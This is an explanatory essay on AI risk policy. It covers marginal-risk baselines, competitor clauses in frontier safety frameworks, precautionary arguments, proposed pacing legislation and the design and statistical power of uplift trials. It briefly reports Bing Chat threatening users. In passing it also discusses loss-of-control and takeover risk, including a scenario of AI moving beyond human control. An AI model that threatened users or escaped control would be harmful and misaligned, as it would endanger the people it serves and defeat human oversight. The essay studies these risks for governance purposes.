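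Anthropic (2026) has largely conceded the point. When it announced a new version of its policy that February, it wrote that pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it had supported also gave ambiguous results. Part of the problem was that more powerful models were available by the time such a study finished.

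When in doubt, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards, as it did in May 2025. But it found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking other companies or governments to do the same. This is a serious problem for the if-then bargain, which was attractive because a threshold would give people who disagree a signal they could all accept. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations mostly call for "a strong argument" that a model is safe, which is more flexible than a test score and easier to dispute. Anthropic has also kept revising the thresholds, and it redefined the novel-weapons threshold in May 2026, according to its version history.

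*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) offers a partial reply. Its lead authors work at the European AI Office, which oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, but they write in a personal capacity. EU law already requires measures to be proportionate. For AI testing, this means that an evaluation must give the regulator useful information about the risk, that no less burdensome test would do as well, and that the burden must not clearly outweigh the information gained.

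They suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only if the cheap ones fail to rule out the risk. Their example is a set of three tests of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. In the cheapest test, the evaluators give the model a lot of guidance. A model that fails even then is unlikely to succeed in the real world, so the regulator may be able to stop there. Passing is only weak evidence of danger, and the regulator can then require a more realistic test. This would spare most developers the cost of the most demanding evaluations.

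Measured uplift is a sensible basis for deciding how much testing to require, but it does not establish how much uplift is too much. Mougan and colleagues do not address uplift thresholds, and they acknowledge that regulators still lack clear methods for judging when an evaluation is proportionate. Quick tests are useful only while models fail them. According to Anthropic, models now pass these tests in biology, which leaves slow studies whose results arrive after the next model is released.

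A conditional rule therefore needs to specify what happens while the evidence is unclear, and this may matter more than the exact wording of the threshold. Mougan and colleagues cite the precautionary principle in EU law as a reason to keep testing until the regulator is adequately confident in the result. Anthropic's practice has been to apply the safeguards in the meantime. Under the company's leaked bill, a model would stay on the market until the government proved its case.

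## The view that rules should not wait for measured uplift

In August 2024 Zoe Lofgren and several other members of Congress wrote to California's governor that there was little scientific evidence that advanced AI models could cause mass casualties. The governor vetoed SB 1047 the following month and asked for practices "rooted in science and fact". In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, the computer scientists Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell quote the letter and the veto message, and answer that too high a standard of proof blocks the rules that would produce the proof. Krueger has also criticised marginal risk as a yardstick, but their argument holds even for someone who accepts that yardstick.

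### Why the evidence is skewed

Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes threatened users. The company fixed the fault but never published an account of the decisions that led to it. No law required one, and a candid account would have been bad publicity.

Some effects are also easier to measure than others. Developers can train a model not to insult an ethnic group and check that the training worked, but the model may still associate that group with worse jobs or traits, which is harder to detect. Uplift is also hard to measure fully, since trials miss any rise in the number of attempts. A legislature that waits for measurements will therefore act first on the harms that are easiest to measure in a laboratory, which may not be the worst.

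Unprecedented harms leave no record until they happen. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. But engineers had found damaged seals after earlier shuttle flights and advised against the launch, and managers overrode them. The case therefore supports a duty to write warnings down and show them to outsiders more than it supports acting without evidence.

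Finally, the industry that would have to obey the rules pays for much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues also found that five of the seventeen people who wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* had company affiliations that the article did not list. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI companies. A note was later added to the article saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it did not identify those affiliations. The authors should have disclosed them, though the omission does not make their argument wrong.

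All this shows that the evidence is unreliable, but not that it understates the danger. A company that calls its model frighteningly capable is also advertising it, and researchers who specialise in AI risk have their own reasons to publish alarming results.

### Substantive rules and process rules

Casper and colleagues' answer depends on a distinction between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules limit how they go about it, usually by requiring them to document, test or report something. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule.

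They concede that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly. Banning the wrong thing deprives people of a useful product and leaves the danger in place, while requiring a report on the wrong thing only wastes some staff time. Reports are also most useful when the government knows least. They are willing to use training cost or computation to decide who must register a model, even though both are poor proxies for risk, because a badly placed threshold only makes a few extra companies fill in forms.

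Their paper lists fifteen objectives of this kind. Developers would register their most advanced systems with the government, assess the risks, pay for an independent assessment, and report on how people use the models after release. They would document their security, the computing power they use and any procedure for shutting a system down. The public would see redacted versions. By the paper's count, the EU fully met nine of the fifteen in February 2025, and the United States met one, by having a government AI institute. State laws such as SB 53 have since narrowed that gap.

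One objective, which no government had adopted, is to let courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors. Without a duty to keep such records, companies have a reason not to write dangers down, because a plaintiff's lawyer can obtain the documents and read them to a jury. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies of this risk. Mandatory records remove the advantage of leaving dangers undocumented, and a developer whose records are less thorough than its competitors' may have to explain the difference in court.

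Casper and colleagues disagree with Bommasani and colleagues less than their paper's tone suggests. Both groups want more transparency and a system for reporting misuse, but Casper and colleagues point out that Bommasani and colleagues gave regulators no particular role in this. So the two sides differ mainly over whether the law should require disclosure.

The two kinds of rule are also harder to separate in practice than in the definition. SB 1047 would have required written safety plans and outside audits, which are process rules, but it would also have forbidden the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Labelling AI-generated content is one of the fifteen objectives, but a labelling rule that developers of open-weight models could not obey, the kind Kapoor and colleagues objected to, would in effect be a ban.

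### Precaution, and the precaution against it

The precautionary principle is an older argument that applies to very large or irreversible harms. In the Rio Declaration, adopted at a 1992 UN conference on the environment, governments agreed that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

The argument is that waiting too long does more harm than acting too early. Righetti's central estimate is that AI adds 0.85 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by bioterrorism. If that is right and a legislature waits two years for better evidence, the delay adds about 1.7 percentage points to the chance of an epidemic. If it is wrong and the legislature acts immediately, developers bear two years of unnecessary costs, and the legislature can then repeal the rule. The 1.7-point figure assumes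 that the rule would remove all the added risk, which no reporting duty could do.

The classic objection is that precaution forbids too much, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued at length in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Regulating a technology also carries risks, so a principle that forbids risky steps also forbids the regulation. Amodei gives an example that counts against his own side when he writes, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that his father died of a disease that was cured just a few years later. A rule that slowed medical research by those few years would also do irreversible harm, to people nobody could identify.

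One reply is to reserve the principle for ruin, meaning irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system. Nassim Taleb and others proposed this in a 2014 paper on genetically modified crops. If a cure comes late, many people die, but society survives and can correct the mistake. The restriction helps, but people on both sides can still describe a route to ruin. Amodei himself rejects a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Judging which route is credible takes evidence, even if not from an uplift trial. The precautionary argument is therefore strongest for measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, and for decisions that cannot be undone, such as publishing a model's weights.

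### Amodei's plan of November 2026

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes legislation based on five principles, none of which requires first showing that a model helps attackers more than existing tools do. Parekh (2026) summarises four of them in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, and the table adds the waiting period.

| Principle | What the law would do | Kind of rule |
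|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | make developers assess every frontier model from the start of training or internal use, and disclose serious incidents | process |
| Testing and auditing | have agencies or licensed third parties test for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks, with power to block a release or a training run | process, with a substantive penalty |
| Embedded evaluators | give outsiders the access of an employee, as bank examiners have | process |
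| Speed limit | bar a much more capable new model from improving later ones for 60 to 90 days at first | substantive |
| Pacing | let an agency stop models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards | substantive |

The argument in *Pitfalls* supports the first and third principles and the testing in the second. It does not justify the power to block, the waiting period or the pacing rule, and for these Amodei needs something like the precautionary argument. One reason he gives is speed. In June 2026, when he already thought transparency laws were not enough, he wrote that AI was "advancing at a lightning pace" while legislation moved very slowly, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic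 CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). This evidence about the pace of development supports the waiting period fairly directly, but it has little bearing on whether a beginner with a chatbot could make a weapon.

Parekh thinks the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a licence to train, since the government could stop a model even without an imminent risk. By contrast, the bill that Anthropic was circulating in October would have made the government prove such a risk in court. The fifth principle also brings back the problem of defining a threshold. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, suggest margins of safety to allow for uncertainty and thresholds that independent bodies help to set. This lets a regulator act before the danger is certain, but it still has to measure the capability and decide how wide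 the margin should be.

Critics attack the plan from both sides. Sacks's complaint about regulatory capture and fixed costs applies most strongly to the audits. He would also rely on product liability. Amodei answers that developers need regulation as well as liability, and that complying with the new law should not protect them from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei on this, but considers the standard that Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate".

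The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the gap between what Amodei recommends and what Anthropic does. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models would bring AI beyond human control. He calculates that Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would then gain 6 × 14 = 84 days, while the period Amodei wants in law would gain between 360 and 540. Häggström would rather the company stopped altogether. The Straits Times attributes the shorter period to investor pressure and competition. This is a fair argument for a law, since a company that waits 90 days alone loses ground to those that don't. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

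Other proposals are vaguer about enforcement or less finished. The day Amodei published his plan, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, with developers proving their safeguards before each step. According to Parekh, they named no role for government. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) worked out the ideas for domestic regulation in *How to pace the US frontier* in less than a week and called them tentative. VandeHei and Allen note that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws.

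### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues compare calls for evidence-based AI policy with the campaigns that delayed action on smoking, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They ask the reader to guess the sources of three statements that the evidence is too weak for action. The statements come from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against climate action, and Lofgren's letter about SB 1047.

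The comparison partly holds. In each case, the companies that would have to comply know more about the product than the public does and pay for research on it, and someone can always ask for one more study. These are good reasons to require disclosure and to ask who is paying the people who want to wait.

The quotations are weaker evidence, because a company that wants to hide a danger and a careful scientist who doubts it will write much the same sentence. The examples also include only warnings that turned out to be right. A fair test of the pattern would include false alarms, such as OpenAI's warning about GPT-2.

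The evidence was different as well. By 1965 researchers had spent fifteen years publishing studies that linked smoking to lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes it. The tobacco industry was disputing a measured harm, whereas people still disagree about whether there is a harm to measure with AI and biological weapons. Cigarette makers also did not ask Congress to restrict cigarettes, but Anthropic is asking for restrictions on AI. This weakens the charge that the AI industry is denying the danger, though a company can also profit from exaggerating it.

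Ozone regulation is the closer parallel. Chemists predicted in 1974 that the gases in spray cans would damage the ozone layer, and in 1978 the United States banned most sprays that used them, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. But that prediction rested on chemical reactions that researchers could test in a laboratory, while a forecast of AI misuse rests partly on what criminals decide to do.

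### What process rules cost

People who want evidence first can object that process rules are a burden too. Casper and colleagues answer that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list. That is a good answer for three rich companies, but university groups and start-ups have made no such promise, and a threshold low enough to include them would impose a real burden.

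The testers can also come to depend on the companies they test. A developer that chooses and pays its own assessor will tend to prefer a lenient one. Anthropic proposed in June 2026 to prevent this "evaluator shopping" by rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, according to *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* in The Decoder. Embedded evaluators would spend long periods inside one company and rely on its cooperation. Resident examiners at large American banks did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis.

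A government can also keep its own process secret. The Trump administration has set up what Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls a de facto licensing system for AI models. By mid-October the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Secret rules give a well-connected company an advantage over its rivals and produce no public evidence about risk. Amodei asks for a defined administrative procedure to avoid this.

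Opponents also fear that reporting duties will lead to bans. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the reports persuaded legislators, and that a democracy should not be protected from information. Their reply is convincing if the information is good. But a company that knows its reports may end up in court has a reason to write them blandly, and a test score without a comparison can overstate the risk. If a mandatory report states that a model answers 90% of virology questions correctly, a legislator may be alarmed without learning that a student with a search engine would have scored 85%.

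## Which baseline AI is compared with

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model, and 50 of every 1,000 beginners who use it complete a difficult task. Whether that result is alarming depends on what the comparison group used.

| What the comparison group uses | Successes per 1,000 | Risk ratio of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| A search engine and no AI | 10 | 5 |
| The best AI model of 2023 | 25 | 2 |
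| A closed version of the same model, with filters | 20 | 2.5 |
| The developer's previous model | 40 | 1.25 |
| A competitor's current model | 50 | 1 |
| Advice from a human expert | 200 | 0.25 |

All six ratios are correct, but they measure different things. Comparing the model with a search engine measures what AI as a whole has added, and comparing it with the previous model measures what this release has added. Comparing it with the closed version measures what publishing the weights has added, provided the closed version's filters work. If users can get round them, the closed group will do as well as the open one and the ratio will fall to 1. The model looks almost useless next to a human expert, but few criminals can find an expert willing to help them, so that comparison matters mainly for attackers with money and contacts, such as the well-funded team in Anthropic's threshold for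 novel weapons.

A developer that wanted a reassuring result could choose a competitor's model as the baseline without misstating anything. Koessler and colleagues noted in 2024 that for many risks nobody had settled whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whose. Some risks have no obvious baseline. Murray and colleagues point out that their method, which starts from the harm attackers do without language models, does not apply neatly to loss of control over AI, because that risk does not exist without AI.

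### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) describes two types of baseline. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one limited to the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline is a world that already has the most dangerous models available. The term "pre-AI" fits 2023 only loosely, because ChatGPT was already public that year. It better fits OpenAI's biological and chemical threshold, which refers to the tools of 2021.

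Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they do not consistently specify which baseline they use. Some companies use both a past year and their competitors as baselines. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, Anthropic's 2025 policy had the company compare a model without safeguards against a fixed 2023 baseline, then let it reconsider the safeguards if a rival went without them. OpenAI likewise used 2021 to decide whether a model was dangerous and its competitors to decide how much protection it needed. Using different baselines can be reasonable because the two decisions are different. But the public cannot interpret a company's statement that its model "adds little risk" without knowing which baseline it used.

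A pre-AI baseline is easier to estimate because records from that period exist. Murray and colleagues base theirs on historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies. No such records exist for a baseline that includes last month's best model, and that baseline changes with every release.

Fixed baseline dates have drawbacks too. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a fixed standard could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. If criminals in 2030 have better ordinary software than they had in 2023, a comparison with 2023 will overstate how much AI contributes to their success.

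### How small increases accumulate

The main danger of a post-AI baseline is that it moves as new models are released. In another invented example, the expected harm from some misuse starts at 100 units a year, and five successive models each add 20% to the level the last one left. Expected harm rises to 120, 144, 173, 207 and then 249 units, about two and a half times the starting level (1.2<sup>5</sup> ≈ 2.49).

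Suppose five AI models are released in turn, and each raises the risk by 20% over what is already available. If the developers' rule is to add safeguards whenever a model raises the risk by more than 25% over that baseline, none of the five triggers it. With a pre-AI baseline, the second model would, because the total is then 44% above the start. The harm each model adds also grows, although the percentage stays the same. If the harm starts at 100 units, the first model adds 20 units and the fifth adds more than 41.

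Alaga and Chen warn that in this way each model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep", and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* compares it to a frog in slowly heating water. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The last recommendation is the hardest to follow, because each company can measure its own models but none is responsible for the total.

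### Clauses about competitors

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions because of a rival only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with the government. From October 2024, it could do so if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI added its own clause about rivals in April 2025. Google DeepMind moved partly the other way that September, when it dropped a line saying that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on what others did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Microsoft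 for taking account of the open-weight models already available, because this makes its judgement depend on how much risk other companies tolerate.

The reasoning behind these clauses has some merit. If a rival sells an equally capable model without filters, an attacker can use that one, and the careful company bears the cost of filters that make no one much safer. OpenAI also attached conditions: it would first confirm that the situation had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

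A company that wants to rely on such a clause has to make three judgements, and Williams and colleagues explain why each is difficult.

1. The rival's model has crossed the danger threshold. Companies struggle to establish this even for their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. For a rival's model they may have only press releases and test scores, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different methods.
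2. The rival's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards confidential, and outsiders cannot detect all of them by using the model. Two companies may also reach the same level of protection by different techniques. Few developers seem to have a rigorous way of measuring how well their own safeguards work.
3. Relaxing the safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. The company has to decide what "meaningfully" means, and which protections it can remove without exceeding that amount.

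If a company got each of the three judgements right four times in five, and its errors were independent, it would get all three right only about half the time (0.8<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.51). In practice the errors are probably biased, because a company that is losing customers to a less careful rival has a motive to conclude that the rival's model is dangerous and badly protected.

The third judgement also depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues identify three conditions for total harm to stay the same: attackers know about the unprotected model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They doubt the first two and think the third unlikely. An attacker may use the best-known chatbot, which may be the one whose filters the company has just relaxed.

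For accidents, the argument fails almost completely. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to one user in a million, a second chatbot with the same fault and as many users doubles the number of people harmed, because its harms add to those of the first rather than replacing them. Loss of control is similar. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of causing it, the chance that at least one does is nearly 2%.

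### The frameworks in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. In the version that took effect in July, it says its previous policy committed it to reducing the risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. This overstates the earlier commitment, because that policy had contained the broad clause about rivals since October 2024. Anthropic now argues that a developer that paused alone might leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible ones could no longer do useful safety research.

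The three scenarios in the new appendix on competitors all concern strengthening safeguards or slowing down. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay development or release.

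In most other situations, the policy allows Anthropic to argue that its models add little to the risk that other AI systems already pose. If the company judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on this argument, it must publish what it knows about its competitors, how the comparison affected its decision, the benefits of going ahead, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must both approve. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to existing risk.

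That promise is the most useful change, because a reader who sees the total each time can notice it rising. But Anthropic would still be reporting on itself, and GovAI worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI still thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow.

According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei wrote on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A company can evidently hold back while its competitors continue, at least for a time.

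OpenAI's position is less settled. OpenAI (2026) still described its Preparedness Framework, which contains the clause on competitors, as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks in May 2026. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August, and *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* shows that the company was still working on a framework for its new training practices in late September. The rewrite would be a good opportunity to state one baseline throughout.

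### Krueger's objection

David Krueger, a co-author of *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argued in 2026 that companies use marginal risk to make unacceptable risks look reasonable. He imagines a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Finding another laboratory that is equally careless would not excuse the first.

Krueger also has practical objections. A company can make each increase in risk look smaller by releasing models more often. In the example of the five models, ten releases that each added about 9.5% would bring the total to the same 249 units. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%. And there are only three to ten leading developers, so dividing the total risk equally gives each at least a tenth of it, which is still far too much if the total is a serious chance of human extinction.

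One reader challenged the division with a hypothetical case. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and whichever builds it first has a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance of disaster is (1 − 0.2<sup>3</sup>) × 0.9, or 89.3%. With two developers it is 86.4%. The third developer therefore adds less than three percentage points, far less than a third of the total.

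Krueger accepted that his division had been too simple, and added that the developers' risks are also correlated because they all use similar technology. He replied that the division is more accurate when the risks are small, and he is right. If three developers each carried an independent 1% risk, the total would be 2.97%, and the third developer would account for almost exactly a third of it. So a company's claim to add almost nothing is most accurate when disaster is nearly certain anyway, which is a poor defence of going ahead. Even in the reader's example, a risk of human extinction of three percentage points is enormous.

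Another reader objected that people build advanced AI because they think their involvement improves the odds of a good outcome, not because their marginal risk is low. Krueger answered that he was criticising institutions for adopting the concept, not individuals' reasons. Anthropic's policy contains both justifications, so each was partly right, the reader about motives and Krueger about institutions.

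Courts do not always accept the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill without it. Some jurisdictions still hold every mine liable. The same reasoning might apply to AI companies, particularly one that recognised a danger, installed a safeguard and then removed it because a competitor had none.

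### At least as safe as the old system

European transport regulation uses a principle known as GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. If a new train control system replaces one under which two people a year die, the operator has to show that no more than two a year will die under the new one. The next system then has to be at least as safe as that one, so small increases in risk cannot accumulate.

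The principle suits AI that takes over an existing job. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same idea, that anyone who wants to replace a process with AI should first compare the two and make sure the change adds no risk. It also notes that organisations often lack reliable data on how well the old process worked, and may have considered it safe mainly because they had used it for a long time.

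General-purpose models fit the principle less well, because a new chatbot is added to search engines and older chatbots rather than replacing them. A legislature could still adapt the rule by requiring that expected harm after a release, counting any new defences, be no higher than before. A developer could then release a model that was better at finding software flaws if the company first helped the makers of widely used software to fix them. But someone would have to estimate the total expected harm, and such estimates are very uncertain for rare catastrophes. Williams and colleagues concede that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, which partly explains why companies prefer it.

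### When an equal model is freely available

The case for a post-AI baseline is strongest when a government or company has to decide about one particular model. If anyone can download an equally capable model, withdrawing this one sends attackers to the other and deprives everyone else of a product. Similarly, a thief gains little by stealing model weights that are no better than free ones. Williams and colleagues think the EU's Code of Practice probably lets companies compare their models with open ones when deciding how well to guard the weights. It is less clear whether the Code allows that comparison for safeguards against misuse.

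How often an equally capable open-weight model is available depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The lag also determines how long safeguards on the best closed model can keep a new ability from attackers. A six-month lag would give defenders time to repair many software flaws, but not to prepare a country for an epidemic. A rule that bound only one country's developers of open-weight models would delay attackers less if developers abroad released equally capable models, since attackers could download those instead.

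*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends comparing a model with standard tools such as internet searches, not with every model already available. It argues that some widely distributed models are dangerous and poorly protected, so including them in the baseline would make progressively worse models acceptable. The standard-tools baseline is right for deciding whether AI has become dangerous enough to need rules, because a model is still harmful when another can do the same damage. It is less helpful for choosing which models to restrict. If a comparison that includes existing AI models shows that filters on one closed model achieve little, the government has reason to examine the next open-weight model before its release and to strengthen the defences that work whichever model an attacker uses.

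## How uplift studies are designed and what they can show

After choosing a baseline, researchers need evidence of how people perform with and without AI. The public evidence comes from randomised trials, within-person comparisons, tests of the model alone, expert judgement and records of real incidents.

### Kinds of evidence

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with AI or with the baseline tools, then compare the results. Random assignment should make the two groups about equally able and motivated. Without it, chatbot users might do better only because more able people choose to use chatbots. Strictly speaking, a trial's result applies only to the participants, task and version of the model tested.

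Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, ran a trial of this kind on an ordinary office task. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from a fictional boss about a business problem, and gave a random selection of them a chatbot. The chatbot raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) among people with less education and by 0.83 among people with more. A single average would hide that difference, and in a study of misuse the people who gain most may matter more than the average.

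A within-person comparison tests the same people with and without AI. It needs fewer participants because it removes differences in ability between groups, but people tend to do better on a second try. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, studied whether an Amazon model helps people with little scientific training to plan attacks with weapons of mass destruction. In a single session, a control group planned with a search engine and a treatment group planned with the model. A crossover group planned with a search engine, then revised its plans with the model in a second session. Comparing the crossover group's two sessions was meant to show how much the model improves an existing plan. But nobody revised a plan without the model, so the comparison can't separate the model's help from the benefit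 of a second session.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to the model alone. They can easily repeat it on every new model, but it does not measure what a person can do with the answers. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Yet a trial with novices that summer found no significant rise in the share who completed a set of laboratory tasks, according to a post for METR by one of its organisers (2026). Red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, has a similar limit. One success shows that the model can produce the output, but not that an ordinary user would get it or could use it.

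Researchers use expert judgement to estimate what nobody can test, such as how many people would attempt an attack or what a future model could do. Murray and colleagues use a structured procedure in which experts make estimates, compare them and then revise them. Experts can still be wrong together, as when the laboratory trial's result surprised most of the biologists and experienced forecasters who had tried to predict it.

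Incident statistics are the only evidence that comes from actual offenders, but they seldom show whether an offender used AI or would have succeeded without it. Chen and colleagues list four reasons why true outcomes are often missing, all of which can apply to crime: nobody can observe them, they take years to emerge, they cost too much to establish, or an organisation that could record them does not. Statistics can still limit estimates of risk. For example, Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on that risk so far.

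### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that 5% of beginners can repair a mechanical clock with the help of a search engine, and that a chatbot raises this to 10%. To plan a trial, researchers first choose two error rates. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none. Power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. The number of people needed in each group is then:

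n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90] ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The term in square brackets measures how much the two success rates would vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the difference the researchers hope to detect. Because the difference is squared, detecting a small one takes many participants. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7.5%, for example, would take nearly 1,500 people per group.

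Few uplift studies are that large. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run such studies or were running them. The studies the interviewees discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three had more than 1,000. With 110 people split into two equal groups, the clock trial would have about one chance in six of detecting the rise from 5% to 10%. It could reliably detect only a rise to at least about 23%. It would also exaggerate any effect it did detect, because the observed gap would have to be at least roughly ten percentage points, twice the true one, to count as significant.

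A finding of "no significant difference" does not mean "no uplift". If 5 of 100 people repair a clock with a search engine and 10 of 100 do so with a search engine and a chatbot, the difference is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from a fall of two percentage points to a rise of twelve. The chatbot might therefore slightly lower the success rate or more than triple it.

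Rare successes are even harder to study. In the earlier hypothetical trial, one person in 1,000 succeeded with a search engine alone, and five in 1,000 with both a search engine and a chatbot. If the chatbot made no difference, each of the six successes would be equally likely to fall in either group, and a split of five to one or more uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The trial's risk ratio of 5 is therefore not statistically significant, even with 2,000 participants. Detecting a rise of that size with 80% power would take about 2,900 people per group.

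Researchers who want to show that AI adds little should decide beforehand how large an increase in the success rate would be tolerable, then run a trial big enough to rule out a larger one. Statisticians call this equivalence testing. The tolerable increase depends on the potential harm. Five percentage points would be harmless for repairing clocks, but a fraction of a point might be too much for making a weapon that could start an epidemic.

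### What distorts the comparison

Even a large trial can mislead, partly because researchers cannot recruit terrorists or professional criminals and so use students, employees or other volunteers. A volunteer may give up after a few failures where a determined attacker would keep trying for months, so a short trial can miss uplift that takes time to appear. But volunteers may also be better taught and better behaved than the people they stand in for. Researchers cannot work out the net effect of these differences from the trial itself.

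Trials usually also cut participants off from human help. Researchers keep them apart so that they don't copy one another, and seldom let them call a knowledgeable friend. This suits a study of a lone attacker, but an attacker with accomplices already has some of the advice the chatbot supplies, so the trial would overstate what AI adds for that person.

Some people in the control group use AI anyway. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed compared this with drug trials, where patients in the control group usually cannot get the drug. Anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. If 10% of the clock trial's control group used a chatbot and gained as much from it as the treatment group, the control group's success rate would rise from 5% to 5.5%. The measured gap would shrink from 5 percentage points to 4.5, and detecting it would take about 550 people per group instead of 430.

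Researchers can correct for participants breaking the rules if they know how many did. They can block websites, lend out restricted laptops, or offer an amnesty at the end so that participants admit what they did. Paying people for success makes their motivation more realistic, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

Participants with access to AI may get much less help from it than it can provide. In the laboratory trial, 40% of them never uploaded an image, although the models could interpret photographs and might have helped diagnose problems. Paskov and colleagues quote an expert who expects little uplift for someone who has never used generative AI, but perhaps a good deal for the same person six months later. A trial therefore measures how well people use a model now, but a company releasing the model also needs to know how well they will use it after a few years' practice.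 Training participants first would bring the trial closer to measuring that.

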